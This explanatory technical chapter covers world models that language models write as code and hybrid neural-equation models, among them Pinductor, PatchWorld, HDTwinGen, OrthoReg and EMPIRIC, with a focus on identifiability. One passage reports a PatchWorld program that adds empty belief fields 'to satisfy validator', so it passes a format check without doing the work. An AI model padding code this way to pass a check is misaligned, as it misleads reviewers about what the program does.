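In 40 of the 49 single proposals on Four Rooms, the transition, observation and reward programs were exactly right, yet the agent won 5% of the time. Six and colleagues attribute this to the filter and the planner, but the agent won 80% of the time with the same filter and planner and the correct programs. Their check for exactness leaves out the initial-state program, which seems a more likely cause. POMDP Coder also had the most trouble with this program on Lava and Unlock.

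### What happens at the edge of the row

In Block, a gripper moves along three columns and has to stack six numbered blocks in order. It sees only the stack below it and the block it is holding, and it doesn't know which column it is in. Pushing against the end of the row does nothing. Some of Pinductor's programs moved the gripper round to the other end instead. For a move to the left, the difference is one line:

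```python
column = max(column - 1, 0)     # correct: stops at the edge
column = (column - 1) % 3       # wrong: reappears at the far end
```

The demonstrations fit both lines equally well, so no score computed from them could have distinguished the two. An optimal solver produced the demonstrations, and in 780 steps it never pushed against the edge, because that would have wasted a move.

The world is small enough for Six and colleagues to compare the programs with the true rules in all 423,360 combinations of state and action. The wrong programs differed from the true rules in one sixth of these combinations, all at the edges. The agent solved 95% of episodes with an exact model and none with the wrong edge rule. The wrong rule implied a shortcut from one end of the row to the other, which the agent repeatedly tried to take. In those episodes, 38% of actions changed nothing, compared with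 6% in the others.

Two of the ten runs began with the wrong rule and kept it through all three episodes, although a single push against the edge contradicts it. Three others began with the right rule and lost it during later repairs, and only one of these got it back.

A wrong rule can also be harmless. In half of the Lava runs, the final program treated lava as a wall that blocks movement, although in the real task the agent can step into lava, which ends the episode. These runs earned 0.46 on average, compared with 0.51 for the exact programs. Walking into lava is a bad move under either rule, so the planner avoids it anyway. The mistake would matter if the agent sometimes slipped, because the planner would treat walking beside lava as safe.

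POMDP Coder made the same mistake in a published example. Its program had a rule that the agent could not step onto a lava square. The records showed the agent's position after it had done so, and the next draft removed the rule.

The program also depends on chance. When Six and colleagues sent the same request for a Block model 50 times, the first three replies contained three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 (36%) were exactly right. The provider's system gave different answers even with a fixed random seed. With varying seeds, 14 of 25 were right, and in another batch of single proposals, 44 of 50 were. Reading one of these programs doesn't show how the others differed.

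### A written belief about a kitchen

Hidden state is harder to infer in text environments because the same fact can be worded in many ways. *PatchWorld* tests its system on seven text environments, including household tasks, a shopping site and the word game Wordle. The language model gets recorded observations and actions and chooses what the program should store. In a kitchen, this might be which drawers are open and where each object was last seen.

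PatchWorld calls this memory a belief, but it contains no probabilities. It is a single record that the program updates in two steps. In simplified form, the cycle is:

```python
belief = predict_belief(belief, action)      # apply the rules
expected = readout_observation(belief, action)
belief = correct_belief(belief, actual_text) # take in what really happened
```

For the first draft of the program, PatchWorld picks examples in which the same kind of action sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so that the language model has to write down the conditions for success. It then replays held-out episodes through the program. In each round of repair, the language model gets up to 16 counterexamples, with expected and actual outputs, and a summary of the errors. PatchWorld accepts a new version only if it lowers the error score over the whole replay set.

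These errors can be very local. In one maze game, the program ended the episode whenever it found the word "Success" in the text, but the game's instructions contained that word in an example. A move that did not end the game exposed the mistake, and fixing it reduced the errors from 127 to 109. With the main language model, repair removed 79% of replay errors overall, but some remained in every environment.

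At each step, a language model proposes several actions, the program predicts the text that would follow each one, and another language-model call chooses among them. This agent completed 76.4% of tasks on average. ReAct, an agent that reasons in words and has no world model, completed 74.4%, and its results varied by 2.3 points between runs, so the program's benefit is small. The program's clearer advantage is that it saves tokens. When a language model made the predictions instead, the agent completed 75.7% of tasks and used about 64,000 extra tokens on each.

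As in CASSANDRA's tests, prediction accuracy did not reliably indicate how well the agent would choose. *PatchWorld* also tests a version with a lookup table of observations from the training data. The table raised the overlap between predicted and actual words from 0.57 to 0.69, but task success fell to 72.9%.

The agent with the program completed only 6.0% of the household tasks, compared with 17.5% for ReAct. One possible reason is that when the agent opens any drawer, the published program predicts just "You open" followed by the drawer's name. It doesn't predict what might be inside, so the prediction doesn't help an agent looking for an apple.

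### When several programs fit the same record

In the earlier example of the robot and the bolted door, suppose one program stores a variable called `bolted`, and another stores one called `painted_on`, meaning that the door is only a picture on a wall. If the robot can only push, both programs predict every observation correctly. If the robot also has a key, their predictions differ. The record of pushes supports only the prediction they share, that pushing this door doesn't work.

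Theory gives some conditions under which data can settle such questions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent can learn hidden states efficiently if it can tell apart the observations that different states produce. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) considers a neural network that learns the state as a list of numbers, and requires the data to contain enough variation in the agent's actions from the same state. Even then, the theorem guarantees recovery of the state only up to a rotation or reflection, so the individual numbers need not correspond to particular facts about the world.

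These theorems don't apply directly to code, but the Block demonstrations lack this kind of variation. At the edge of the row, the solver always moved inwards or handled a block. Five of the nine kinds of action that Six and colleagues distinguish, covering 24% of the possible transitions, never appeared in the demonstrations. A list of the missing kinds of action helps readers decide which lines of code to trust, because they can't tell from the code alone which lines the data tested.

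*PatchWorld* uses held-out episodes to choose between the many programs that can fit the same records, from a table of memorised answers to a compact set of rules. This works against memorising, but it doesn't help when the held-out episodes have the same gaps as the training data. For example, the Block solver never touches the edge, so more of its demonstrations wouldn't show what happens there.

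The published household program creates fields called `hypotheses` and `hidden_state`, under the comment "Adding latent belief fields to satisfy validator". Its update functions appear to carry these fields along without ever putting anything in them. The fields are there only to pass a format check, though their names could make a reader think that the program weighs several possibilities.

Comparing several drafts helps find doubtful lines. Pinductor already lists the situations where its drafts disagree, and a person could read that list. Agreement is weaker evidence that a line is correct, because all the drafts come from the same language model. Eight of the ten Block runs had the correct edge rule before the agent started to act, although neither the description nor the demonstrations contained it. Six and colleagues don't count this as learning from data, since the language model may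 make edges block movement by default. In a game where objects leaving one side of the screen return on the other, the same default would have made most of the drafts agree on the wrong rule.

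## A neural term added to written equations: HDTwinGen and OrthoReg

Engineers and doctors often know only part of the equation behind a system. For example, the effect of gravity on a pendulum is easy to write down, but the friction in its bearing isn't. An additive hybrid keeps the known part as code and trains a neural network to supply the rest:

next change = written equation + neural network

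For a quantity y that changes continuously, the change is dy/dt, the rate at which y changes at a given moment. A computer produces a rollout by adding up these changes over many small time steps.

CASSANDRA gives code and networks different variables to predict, so a reader can tell which part produced which number. In an additive hybrid, both parts contribute to the same number, and the data contain only the sum. A clearly named rate in the code can therefore be wrong even if the model predicts perfectly.

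### A language model drafts the equation

Experts traditionally designed such hybrids by hand. *Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems* (Holt, Liu and van der Schaar, 2024) introduced HDTwinGen, a system that automates this design. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular real system, such as one patient's tumour.

A person first describes the variables and the purpose of the model, and decides whether it may contain neural networks. A language model then fills in a code template. Here is a toy model in this style for a tumour under chemotherapy:

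```python
class Tumour(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.growth = nn.Parameter(torch.tensor(0.1))
        self.kill = nn.Parameter(torch.tensor(0.5))
        self.net = SmallNetwork(inputs=2, outputs=1)

    def forward(self, volume, drug):
        written = self.growth * volume - self.kill * drug * volume
        return written + self.net(volume, drug)
```

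The values 0.1 and 0.5 are placeholders. The fitting step adjusts `growth`, `kill` and the network's weights together by gradient descent to reduce the mean squared error on recorded trajectories. A model has a separate component for each state variable, so a model of hares and lynxes has one component per species.

HDTwinGen then measures the error on separate validation trajectories, for the whole model and for each component. A second language-model agent compares the best drafts so far and suggests changes, such as removing a parameter or adding a nonlinear term. The first agent uses these suggestions to write the next draft. After a fixed number of rounds, HDTwinGen keeps the draft with the lowest validation error.

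The language model searches for the form of the equation, and gradient descent fits its parameters. This split makes sense because the language model's own parameter values were poor. In the lung cancer task without treatment, fitting the parameters of a first draft cut its error from 5,450 to 216, and the full loop cut it to 4.41.

### How well the hybrids predicted

Holt and colleagues compared HDTwinGen with several other methods on six datasets. The table gives mean squared errors on test data, with 95% confidence intervals over ten runs. APHYNITY is a 2021 method that adds a network to a known physical equation and penalises the network's size. The transformer is a purely neural model.

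| Dataset | HDTwinGen | Transformer | APHYNITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, no treatment | 4.41 ± 8.07 | 7.48 ± 1.06 | 9.06 ± 1.37 |
| Lung cancer, chemotherapy | 0.089 ± 0.045 | 0.348 ± 0.062 | 81.6 ± 81.3 |
| Lung cancer, chemotherapy and radiotherapy | 0.131 ± 0.198 | 0.216 ± 0.035 | 1,210 ± 1,690 |
| Hares and lynxes | 291 ± 30 | 716 ± 43 | 321 ± 13 |
| Plankton (millionths) | 2.5 ± 2.2 | 36.9 ± 18.3 | 42.1 ± 34.5 |
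| COVID-19 | 1.72 ± 2.28 | 0.31 ± 0.22 | 88.8 ± 10.0 |

Holt and colleagues write that HDTwinGen had the lowest error throughout, but the transformer did better on COVID-19. HDTwinGen's lead is clear for chemotherapy and plankton. In the other three rows, its confidence interval overlaps the next-best method's.

The written equations seem to help most in conditions unlike the training data. When Holt and colleagues tested models on tumour states outside the training range, HDTwinGen's error rose from 0.009 to 0.085, while the transformer's rose from 0.026 to about 11,900.

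A later paper, *Continuously Updating Digital Twins using Large Language Models* (Amad, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), ranked HDTwinGen second of nine methods, behind its own CALM-DT. CALM-DT prompts a language model for every next state and shows it records of similar patients. The comparison isn't independent, because van der Schaar worked on both systems. For cystic fibrosis, HDTwinGen's mean squared error was 69.8, compared with 55.3 for CALM-DT and 65.1 for a simple prediction from the most similar patients. For lung tumours, CALM-DT's error of 79.4 was close to HDTwinGen's 80.6, and HDTwinGen had the lower mean absolute error.

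CALM-DT has no equation for a reader to edit, which is a drawback when conditions change. Holt and colleagues added a lockdown to their COVID-19 simulator after training, so the training data contained no example of one. A language model adapted the HDTwinGen model to the lockdown by changing a single parameter, while the other data-driven methods would have needed new data. This is a strong argument for keeping part of the model readable, but such an edit works only if the parameter measures the quantity it is named after.

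### A perfect fit with the wrong rate

Suppose the amount y of a drug in the blood follows dy/dt = −0.5y, and the model is

dy/dt = −k × y + network(y)

A written rate k of 0.5 fits perfectly if the network outputs zero, and so does a rate of 0.2 if the network has learned −0.3y. The two models make the same prediction for every value of y, so no measurement of y can show which is right.

*When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) calls a parameter structurally non-identifiable if even noise-free measurements cannot determine it, and practically non-identifiable if the available data do not. The drug's written rate is structurally non-identifiable, so more data won't determine it. A good fit is also no longer evidence for the written equation, because the network can compensate for whatever the equation gets wrong.

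The wrong split gives wrong predictions once someone edits the model. Suppose a second drug halves the true rate from 0.5 to 0.25. Someone who halves the written rate of 0.2 gets 0.1, but the network still contributes 0.3, so the edited model predicts a rate of 0.4. HDTwinGen can have this problem because its fitting step minimises only prediction error, and every split with the same sum has the same error.

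*Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (Kon, de Vos and colleagues, 2023) shows the same ambiguity in an experiment on a hospital X-ray machine. The researchers predicted the motor voltage needed for a planned movement. Their written equation covered gravity, inertia and simple damping, and a network learned the cable forces and the more complicated friction. On its own, the physical model had a root-mean-square error of 0.321 volts.

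Adding a network and training for accuracy alone cut the error to 0.046 volts, but the network contributed 1.410 volts, over four times what the physical model had missed. Kon and colleagues then penalised the network for producing signals that the physical terms could produce. This reduced the error to 0.038 volts and the network's contribution to 0.325 volts, about what the physical model had missed. The two hybrids were almost equally accurate, but only the second's physical part could serve as a baseline.

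### Why the smallest residual can still mislead

The simplest remedy is to penalise the size of the residual, here the network's output. Training then minimises

(average squared prediction error) + λ × (average squared network output)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the drug example, this restores the written rate to 0.5, because the written term can do all the work and the network can output zero.

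The remedy works in that example because the written term can express the entire true equation. Now suppose the true equation is dy/dt = −0.5y + 0.1y³, the recorded values of y are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the code still contains only −k × y, so the network should supply 0.1y³. Over this range y³ somewhat resembles a straight line, so changing k can fit part of the cubic term that the network should supply.

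The best multiple of y for approximating y³ is the average of y⁴ divided by the average of y², or (1/5) ÷ (1/3) = 0.6. The cubic term therefore splits into

0.1y³ = 0.06y + (0.1y³ − 0.06y)

The smallest residual is the part in brackets. The other 0.06y goes into the written term, which becomes −0.44y. The model still predicts correctly, but 0.44 is not the true coefficient.

The written rate also depends on the range of y in the data. If y ranges from −2 to 2, the best multiple is 2.4 instead of 0.6, and the written rate falls from 0.44 to 0.26. Two laboratories could therefore study the same system and report different rates. Each rate would correctly describe the best straight-line fit to that laboratory's data, but neither would be the coefficient in the true equation.

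The size penalty relies on the written terms being chosen in advance and on the missing effects not resembling those terms over the recorded data. If the terms were chosen in advance but the missing effects do resemble them, the penalty still gives a unique answer, though the coefficients may be wrong.

### When the equation itself is being discovered

*OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) addresses the case where the written terms are not fixed in advance. The learner starts with a library of candidates, such as y, y² and sin y, and has to find the few that matter. It usually does this with a sparsity penalty on the absolute size of every coefficient, which drives most of them to zero. But this penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the correct terms, and the network can compensate for the shrinkage.

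They prove this with a small example in which the true equation is the sum of two library terms, φ₁ + φ₂. The terms are independent in the sense used here: the average of their product over the data is zero. Each has an average square of one. With a sparsity penalty of strength μ and a size penalty of strength λ, provided μ isn't too large, the best fit is

written coefficient = 1 − μ(1 + λ) ÷ (2λ)

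network's share of each term = μ ÷ (2λ)

In the experiments, the version with a size penalty used μ = 0.001 and λ = 0.005. With these values, the written coefficients in the example are about 0.90 and the network supplies 0.10 of each term, even though the library could have expressed the entire equation.

Raising the size penalty λ to 1 would bring the written coefficients back to 0.999, but it would also halve the network's contribution to anything the library can't express, which is what the network was added to model.

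OrthoReg replaces the size penalty with a penalty on overlap:

λ × Σⱼ (average of network(x) × φⱼ(x))²

The average runs over the recorded states x, and the sum over the library terms. In the drug example, a network that has learned −0.3y has an average product with y of −0.3 × 1/3 = −0.1, so OrthoReg penalises it. The residual 0.1y³ − 0.06y has an average product with y of 0.1/5 − 0.06/3 = 0, so OrthoReg does not penalise it. Functions with an average product of zero are called orthogonal, which gives the method its name.

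In the two-term example, OrthoReg and the size penalty give the same written coefficients if μ and λ are the same. OrthoReg's advantage is that a researcher can raise λ without suppressing the part of the network's output that lies outside the library. But it doesn't undo the sparsity penalty's shrinking of the coefficients, which Richter and Kilbertus point out remains as prediction error.

OrthoReg also can't recover 0.5 in the cubic example, because the written rate that leaves no overlap is 0.44. Richter and Kilbertus accept this limit and describe the result as a way of dividing up the data, not as a discovery of laws that the library lacks.

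### OrthoReg's experiments

The main test is a simulated pendulum with gravity, damping and three extra forces that the library of 20 candidate terms doesn't contain. Richter and Kilbertus compared a purely written equation with two hybrids. All three models used the same library, and the known part of the pendulum needs three of its terms.

| Measure | Written terms only | Hybrid, size penalty | OrthoReg |
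|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for the terms found | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Number of terms kept | 11.4 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Error in rates of change, familiar conditions | 0.0127 | 0.0141 | 0.0189 |
| Same, all pendulum parameters 20% higher | 941 | 218 | 2.45 |
| Error in rollouts from unfamiliar starting positions | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.01 |

The F1 score is 1 if a method finds all the right terms and no others. The errors are relative to the size of the true values, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. Another table in *OrthoReg* gives 3,400, 790 and 2 for the test with higher parameters, so the improvement over the size penalty is about 90-fold or 400-fold depending on the table.

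OrthoReg clearly found a shorter and more accurate list of terms, but in familiar conditions its error over whole trajectories was about 12 times that of the hybrid with a size penalty. A researcher who chose between them on ordinary test data would pick the size-penalty hybrid, whose equation is less accurate.

Some of the improvement may have other causes. Richter and Kilbertus tuned the two hybrids separately and chose a sparsity penalty three times as strong for OrthoReg. The stronger penalty would tend to remove terms by itself. They also ran a standard method with no network, which selects terms and then refits their coefficients without shrinking them. It reached an F1 score of 0.70 on the pendulum, better than the hybrid with a size penalty, but its rollouts diverged, so it needed something to model the missing forces.

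The F1 score also depends only on which terms are present, not on their coefficients. In the pendulum, true damping contributes −0.2 times the angular velocity, but one of the missing forces is +0.15 × tanh(velocity), which is nearly a straight line at low speeds. If velocities were spread evenly between −1 and 1, and damping were the only term affected, a split without overlap would put the written damping at about 0.07 instead of 0.2. The F1 score would still count the term as correct, but a reader would take the damping to be about a third of its true value.

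Results on other systems were mixed. In a predator–prey simulation, the methods hardly differed. In a simulated epidemic with effects far outside the library, OrthoReg had the lowest error after a change of parameters, but in familiar conditions its error was about three times that of the hybrid with a size penalty. On the pendulum, OrthoReg lost its advantage when measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or more. The method therefore assumes fairly clean data and a library that covers a meaningful part of the true equation. If the missing effects resemble library terms, OrthoReg still separates the two cleanly, but the separation is incorrect.

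### More varied data and more than one system

Better experiments can reduce practical non-identifiability. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) fitted a hybrid of one written equation and one small network to an oscillator. With 500 measurements per variable from a single experiment, the model reproduced the trajectories well, but the widest parameter confidence interval was 881%. Splitting the same amount of data between two experiments with different starting positions reduced this to 278%, and then removing small, uncertain parameters reduced it to 84%.

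This remedy assumes that the experimenter can choose varied starting conditions and that a small network is enough. Varied data rule out explanations that happened to agree in the first experiment, but they can't distinguish 0.2 + 0.3 from 0.5, because the two always give the same result.

*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to look for a flat solution, where small changes in the parameters hardly affect the error. The method relies on the hypothesis that flat solutions tend to have better scientific parameters, and experiments on several physical systems support this. But the paper also warns that the correct parameter needn't be the one that predicts best on new data.

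Another approach uses several versions of a system at once. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2024) studies models that infer a system's properties from a short recording. In the main example, the recordings come from many different pendulums. The written equation covers gravity and has one unknown parameter, the pendulum's natural frequency. The network receives three hidden numbers, which should represent the damping and the strength and frequency of an outside push.

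Ordinary training can't determine those three numbers. The model could scramble them in any way that preserves their overall distribution, and the network could learn to unscramble them and make the same predictions. The written equation can't learn to unscramble them because its form is fixed. But as in the drug example, a flexible network can still fit some of what the equation is meant to describe.

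As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it learns how to handle a new one. Each recording comes with a few others from the same pendulum, and the model uses these to narrow down the hidden numbers. If there are d hidden numbers and e statistics describe the distribution of each, the theorem requires at least d × e + 1 sufficiently different systems. For three numbers, each with a mean and a variance, that makes seven pendulums. In the experiment, the match between the learned and true numbers, where 1 is perfect, passed 0.85 with seven pendulums and levelled off from eight.

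When the models only had to reproduce recordings they had seen, an existing hybrid without meta-learning did slightly better than the new method, with an error of 0.027 compared with 0.029. When they had to predict the same pendulum from a new starting position, the existing hybrid's error rose to 1.74 and the new method's only to 0.069. The error in the written equation's frequency also fell, from 0.041 to 0.016. In a simulated double pendulum, however, the error in the written equations' parameter barely changed, from 0.397 to 0.385.

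Even after meta-learning, a reader can't assume that the first hidden number is the damping. The main theorem guarantees recovery of the numbers only up to a linear transformation, which may mix them. On the single pendulum, the match was 0.99 when Ye and colleagues allowed for this mixing, but 0.55 when they compared the numbers one by one.

Meta-learning also requires information about which recordings come from the same system. For videos of a real double pendulum, Ye and colleagues used the seven preceding samples, which worked well, but they acknowledge that the method doesn't apply when no such information exists. The theorem also assumes that different hidden values always lead to different trajectories. This excludes models in which the neural rate can offset any change in the written rate, so the theorem doesn't solve the drug example.

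### A small residual over a long rollout

A small residual isn't necessarily harmless when a planner adds it up over many steps. Suppose the network's output is always too high by a small amount ε. If a difference between the simulated and true states grows at a rate a, the error after time t is

error = (ε ÷ a) × (eᵃᵗ − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and a = −0.5, differences shrink and the error levels off at 0.02. With the same ε and a = 0.5, differences grow and the error reaches about 2.9 after ten units of time. So limiting the residual's size can't by itself guarantee a usable rollout.

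A residual can also be small in the data and large elsewhere. In the cubic example, the correct residual, 0.1y³ − 0.06y, never exceeds 0.04 in magnitude while y stays between −1 and 1. At y = 3 it is 2.52, because the written part predicts that y falls at a rate of 1.32 when it actually rises at a rate of 1.2. A network trained only between −1 and 1 gets no data at y = 3, and neither the size penalty nor the overlap penalty applies to its output there.

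Published rollouts give little reason to trust these models outside their training data. In Richter and Kilbertus's pendulum test, all three models had errors of about 1 from unfamiliar starting positions, no better than predicting zero throughout. Richter and Kilbertus also trained models on a system with two resting positions, using data from around only one of them. Around the other, the error was 4.9 for OrthoReg and 7.5 for the hybrid with a size penalty, both too large for a planner to use. When Ye and colleagues continued their rollouts beyond the period covered by training, all the hybrids became less accurate, though the one with meta-learning did so more slowly.

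A declared limit on the network's output would prevent the largest errors, but a limit of 0.04 based on the recorded data would also block the correct residual at y = 3. If the correction were written as code, as in EMPIRIC, a reader could at least work out what it predicts at y = 3 before a robot reaches that state.

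## A correction written as code: EMPIRIC's robot experiments

A robot that has never used glue can start with a good model of the world, because a physics engine already predicts how solid objects fall, slide and collide. The engine only lacks the rule that glued blocks bond after a while. In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that experiments with unfamiliar objects, writes the missing rule as a program and adds it to the engine.

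EMPIRIC calls the added program a residual, but unlike the neural terms in the previous section, it needn't be a number added to a prediction. For example, glue changes which movements are possible, so the program fastens two blocks together, and the engine then computes how the joined pair moves.

### What the engine supplies

The engine is PyBullet, a Python package for simulating physics. It already has the shapes of all the objects in the scene, and the robot has ready-made skills such as picking up a block or pushing a switch. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 can rehearse these skills in simulation any number of times, but it can take only a limited number of steps in the environment. The agent receives noisy measurements of named features, so it doesn't have to find the objects in images.

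At each step of the combined model, the engine first moves the objects. The agent's program then updates its own memory, and then applies forces, joins objects or changes quantities such as water temperature. The memory update reads only the action and features the robot could observe, so the same code can run on real observations and inside a simulated rollout.

### From a surprising lift to a glue program

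In the Bridge task, the robot has to glue blocks into a span and rest it on two legs. The first mismatch appears when the robot lifts one block of a glued pair. The engine predicts that the other block will stay on the table, but it rises too.

To tell such a mismatch from noise, EMPIRIC replays the recorded actions in the model and divides each error by an allowance. The allowance combines the sensor noise (5 mm for positions in Bridge) with 5% of the range over which the feature varied. If heights varied by 20 cm, the allowance is a little over 1 cm, so if a block rises 15 cm when the model predicted no rise, the error is about ten allowances. EMPIRIC also tries other parameter settings, such as different friction. If the typical error for a stretch of the recording is still above two allowances with the settings that fit it best, EMPIRIC leaves that stretch out of the fit and reports it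 to the agent as evidence of a missing mechanism.

A rule that glued blocks always stick would explain this lift but not another one, in which a pair that looks the same comes apart. The pairs differ in how long they have been touching, which the current scene doesn't show. The program therefore has to remember contact time. Here is a simplified version in EMPIRIC's format:

```python
class GlueWorld(BaseSimulator):
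    AGENT_PARAM_SPECS = [ParamSpec("cure_steps", 60, lo=1, hi=300)]
    MODEL_STATE_INIT = {}                 # contact time of each pair

    @classmethod
    def update_model_state(cls, seen, contact, params, action):
        for pair in touching_glued_pairs(seen):
            contact[pair] = contact.get(pair, 0) + 1

    def _domain_specific_step(self):
        for pair, steps in self.model_state.items():
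            if steps >= self.agent_param("cure_steps"):
                join(self, pair)          # the engine does the rest
```

The curing time is a parameter, and each lift narrows it down. If one pair came apart after 40 steps of contact and another held after 90, the true value lies between the two. EMPIRIC represents this uncertainty with 16 draws, each with its own curing time and memory. After 60 steps of contact, a pair has bonded in a draw with a curing time of 50 but not in one with a curing time of 80.

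To plan, the agent simulates each candidate sequence of skills under every draw and picks the sequence that succeeds most often. If all values from 40 to 90 are equally likely, lifting after 80 steps works in about 80% of draws, and lifting after 90 works in all of them. The agent also attaches an expected outcome to each skill, such as the predicate `Attached(a, b)`. If the outcome holds in fewer than half the draws after the real lift, execution stops by default, and the agent can change the plan, refit the parameters or rewrite the program.

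The agent used the learned Bridge model to check individual placements. The model mispredicted the pose of the lifted beam, so the agent measured the real beam's tilt before choosing the release height.

### Choosing an experiment

The same draws can show which experiment is worth its cost. For each candidate, EMPIRIC calculates

information = H(average of rᵢ) − average of H(rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the probability that a predicate will read true if draw i is correct. H is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. If the robot lifts the pair after 65 steps, half the draws predict that it will hold and half that it will come apart. With negligible sensor noise, each draw is certain of its own answer, so the lift is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Lifting after 85 steps is worth only 0.47 bits because 90% of the draws already agree. A pure coin toss is worth nothing, since every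 draw gives 50% and the score is 1 − 1 = 0.

This score can't reveal a missing mechanism, because all the draws run the same program. Until the agent adds glue to the program, every draw predicts that the blocks will separate, so lifting them scores zero, even though it is the most useful experiment available. The agent's instructions warn that "a parameter sweep cannot detect an omitted mechanism". They tell it to compare programs with different structures and look for an experiment for which those programs predict different results, but the agent has to think of the rival programs itself.

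*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an experiment. In one of its simulated worlds, a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided. Either the balls exchange colours or each flips to the other colour, and a collision between red and blue looks the same either way. GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls, and both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

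### Two gusts of wind

Liang and colleagues also tried EMPIRIC on a real robot arm with a fan and two dominoes, one of solid green wood and one of hollow gray plastic. The agent did not know the dominoes' masses or the strength of the wind. Its first goal was to land the lighter domino in a target patch.

The agent blew at the green domino first because its draws disagreed most about the result. They could disagree only because the agent had already guessed that a fan makes wind, so here the mechanism came before any mismatch. The green domino didn't move. The gray one, also about 25 cm from the fan, fell over and travelled 12.1 cm into the patch. The core of the wind program, slightly shortened, is:

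```python
def wind(p, t, hold):
    if t < hold:                                  # button held down
        return p["F0"]
    return p["F0"] * exp(-(t - hold) / p["tau_s"])   # fan slowing down
```

The table compares what the agent assumed before the gusts with what it inferred from them. Each entry is a mean and a standard deviation. The entries in the first column come from the ranges of equally likely values the agent started with.

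| Quantity | Before the gusts | After the gusts |
|---|---|---|
| Green mass (kg) | 0.215 ± 0.107 | 0.299 ± 0.060 |
| Gray mass (kg) | 0.215 ± 0.107 | 0.160 ± 0.073 |
| Friction coefficient | 0.525 ± 0.217 | 0.617 ± 0.148 |
| Wind force (newtons) | 0.775 ± 0.419 | 0.403 ± 0.141 |
| Decay time (seconds) | 3.05 ± 1.70 | 3.28 ± 1.46 |

The gusts provided information about the wind force but almost none about how quickly it dies down. Someone who saw only the fitted value of 3.28 seconds might mistake it for a measurement.

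For the test, the researchers moved the patch farther away and asked the agent to get the heavier, green domino into it. The model predicted that the fan couldn't blow the green domino there from any starting position, so the agent stood the gray domino upwind to knock the green one in. The predicted slide was 10.1 ± 2.3 cm, and the measured slide was 9.9 cm. The agent had never tried two dominoes together, but the engine already contained the rules for collisions. The result is impressive after two gusts, but it comes from a single run.

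The agent couldn't determine the masses themselves from the gusts. Doubling both masses and the wind force would leave every movement the same, because weight and friction would double too. The green domino's failure to move also sets no upper limit on its mass, so the prediction depended on the agent's assumption that it weighed at most 0.40 kg. A neural residual can hide a similar ambiguity, but here every quantity is named, and weighing the objects on a kitchen scale would resolve it.

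The wind force in the code doesn't depend on distance from the fan, so the model would predict the same push at two metres as at 25 cm. The agent had no data showing that distance matters, because both gusts hit a domino at about the same distance. A reader can spot this omission in the code before the robot relies on the model, which would be much harder with a network trained on the same gusts.

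### Twenty-five simulated runs

The main evaluation used five simulated domains: Bridge, toppling dominoes, floating a box on balloons, boiling water, and blowing a ball with fans. Each agent had five runs per domain, and a run counted as a success only if the agent solved every training and test task.

| Agent | What it had | Runs solved, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | Engine, added mechanisms, fitted parameters with uncertainty | 25 |
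| Oracle dynamics | The true mechanisms and parameters | 25 |
| No explicit uncertainty | EMPIRIC with single best estimates | 21 |
| No harness fitting | EMPIRIC without the supplied fitting tool | 20 |
| Direct agent | No supplied simulator | 16 |
| Standalone simulator | Its own model, in the style of WorldCoder | 16 |
| Direct + scene | Scene files and engine code | 14 |

EMPIRIC's lead over the last three agents is too large to be luck. The ablations, which each remove one part of the system, are less conclusive. The test Liang and colleagues used on the baselines gives p-values of about 0.05 for removing the fitting tool and 0.11 for removing explicit uncertainty. Five of the nine failures in these two versions came from Balloons, where the agent can't undo a release and the balloons burst on the ceiling. In Boil, the agent without the fitting tool solved every run and needed fewer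 steps than EMPIRIC (988 compared with 1,331).

The baselines included neither a neural residual nor an agent that could only fit the engine's existing parameters. The results therefore show the value of building on an engine, but they don't show that written corrections beat learned ones. Domino comes closest to plain parameter fitting. In the run Liang and colleagues describe, EMPIRIC added no mechanism and only raised the friction from 0.10 to 0.50. EMPIRIC took a median of 107 minutes per run, compared with 64 for the direct agent.

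### TossingBot's single number

Earlier hybrids usually learned the correction with a network. *TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019) trained a robot arm to throw objects into boxes beyond its reach. A textbook formula for projectiles gave the release speed, and a network added a correction based on an image of the objects. With the correction, 84.7% of throws of familiar objects landed in the right box, compared with 61.3% for the formula alone. For new objects, the figures were 82.3% and 58.5%.

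The network corrects the robot's command rather than a prediction of the next state. It outputs a single number to account for both the air resistance on a ping-pong ball and the extra swing of a screwdriver held by its shaft, so a reader can't tell how much each contributes. Training also took 15,000 steps. But a correction written as code would need each object's shape, weight distribution and position in the grip, and a network was a sensible way to estimate their combined effect from an image.

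### When the residual can become code

Glue and wind are well suited to being modeled in code because a few variables largely determine their effects, and a language model can already supply the rough form of the rules. EMPIRIC's agent also had hints. In Bridge, the blocks had a feature called `glue_top`, and the opening message mentioned "hidden mechanisms".

Agents do much worse without such help. Yang and colleagues let 12 language models explore simulated worlds in which one physical law had changed, without giving them a task or telling them about the change. GPT-6-Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other models never did. Giving it a task and a clue raised its rate to 28.6%. Its claims nearly always had experimental support, but they were often incomplete. In one world, it showed that the red balls it tested attracted each other but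 not how the attraction changed with distance, a gap much like the one in EMPIRIC's wind program.

A law can predict well and still be wrong. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), language models chose experiments in 22 worlds with unusual physics and submitted each law as a Python function with an explanation. The strongest models passed only about half the worlds and consistently failed where they had to find hidden structure, such as invisible particles. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't have the best explanations.

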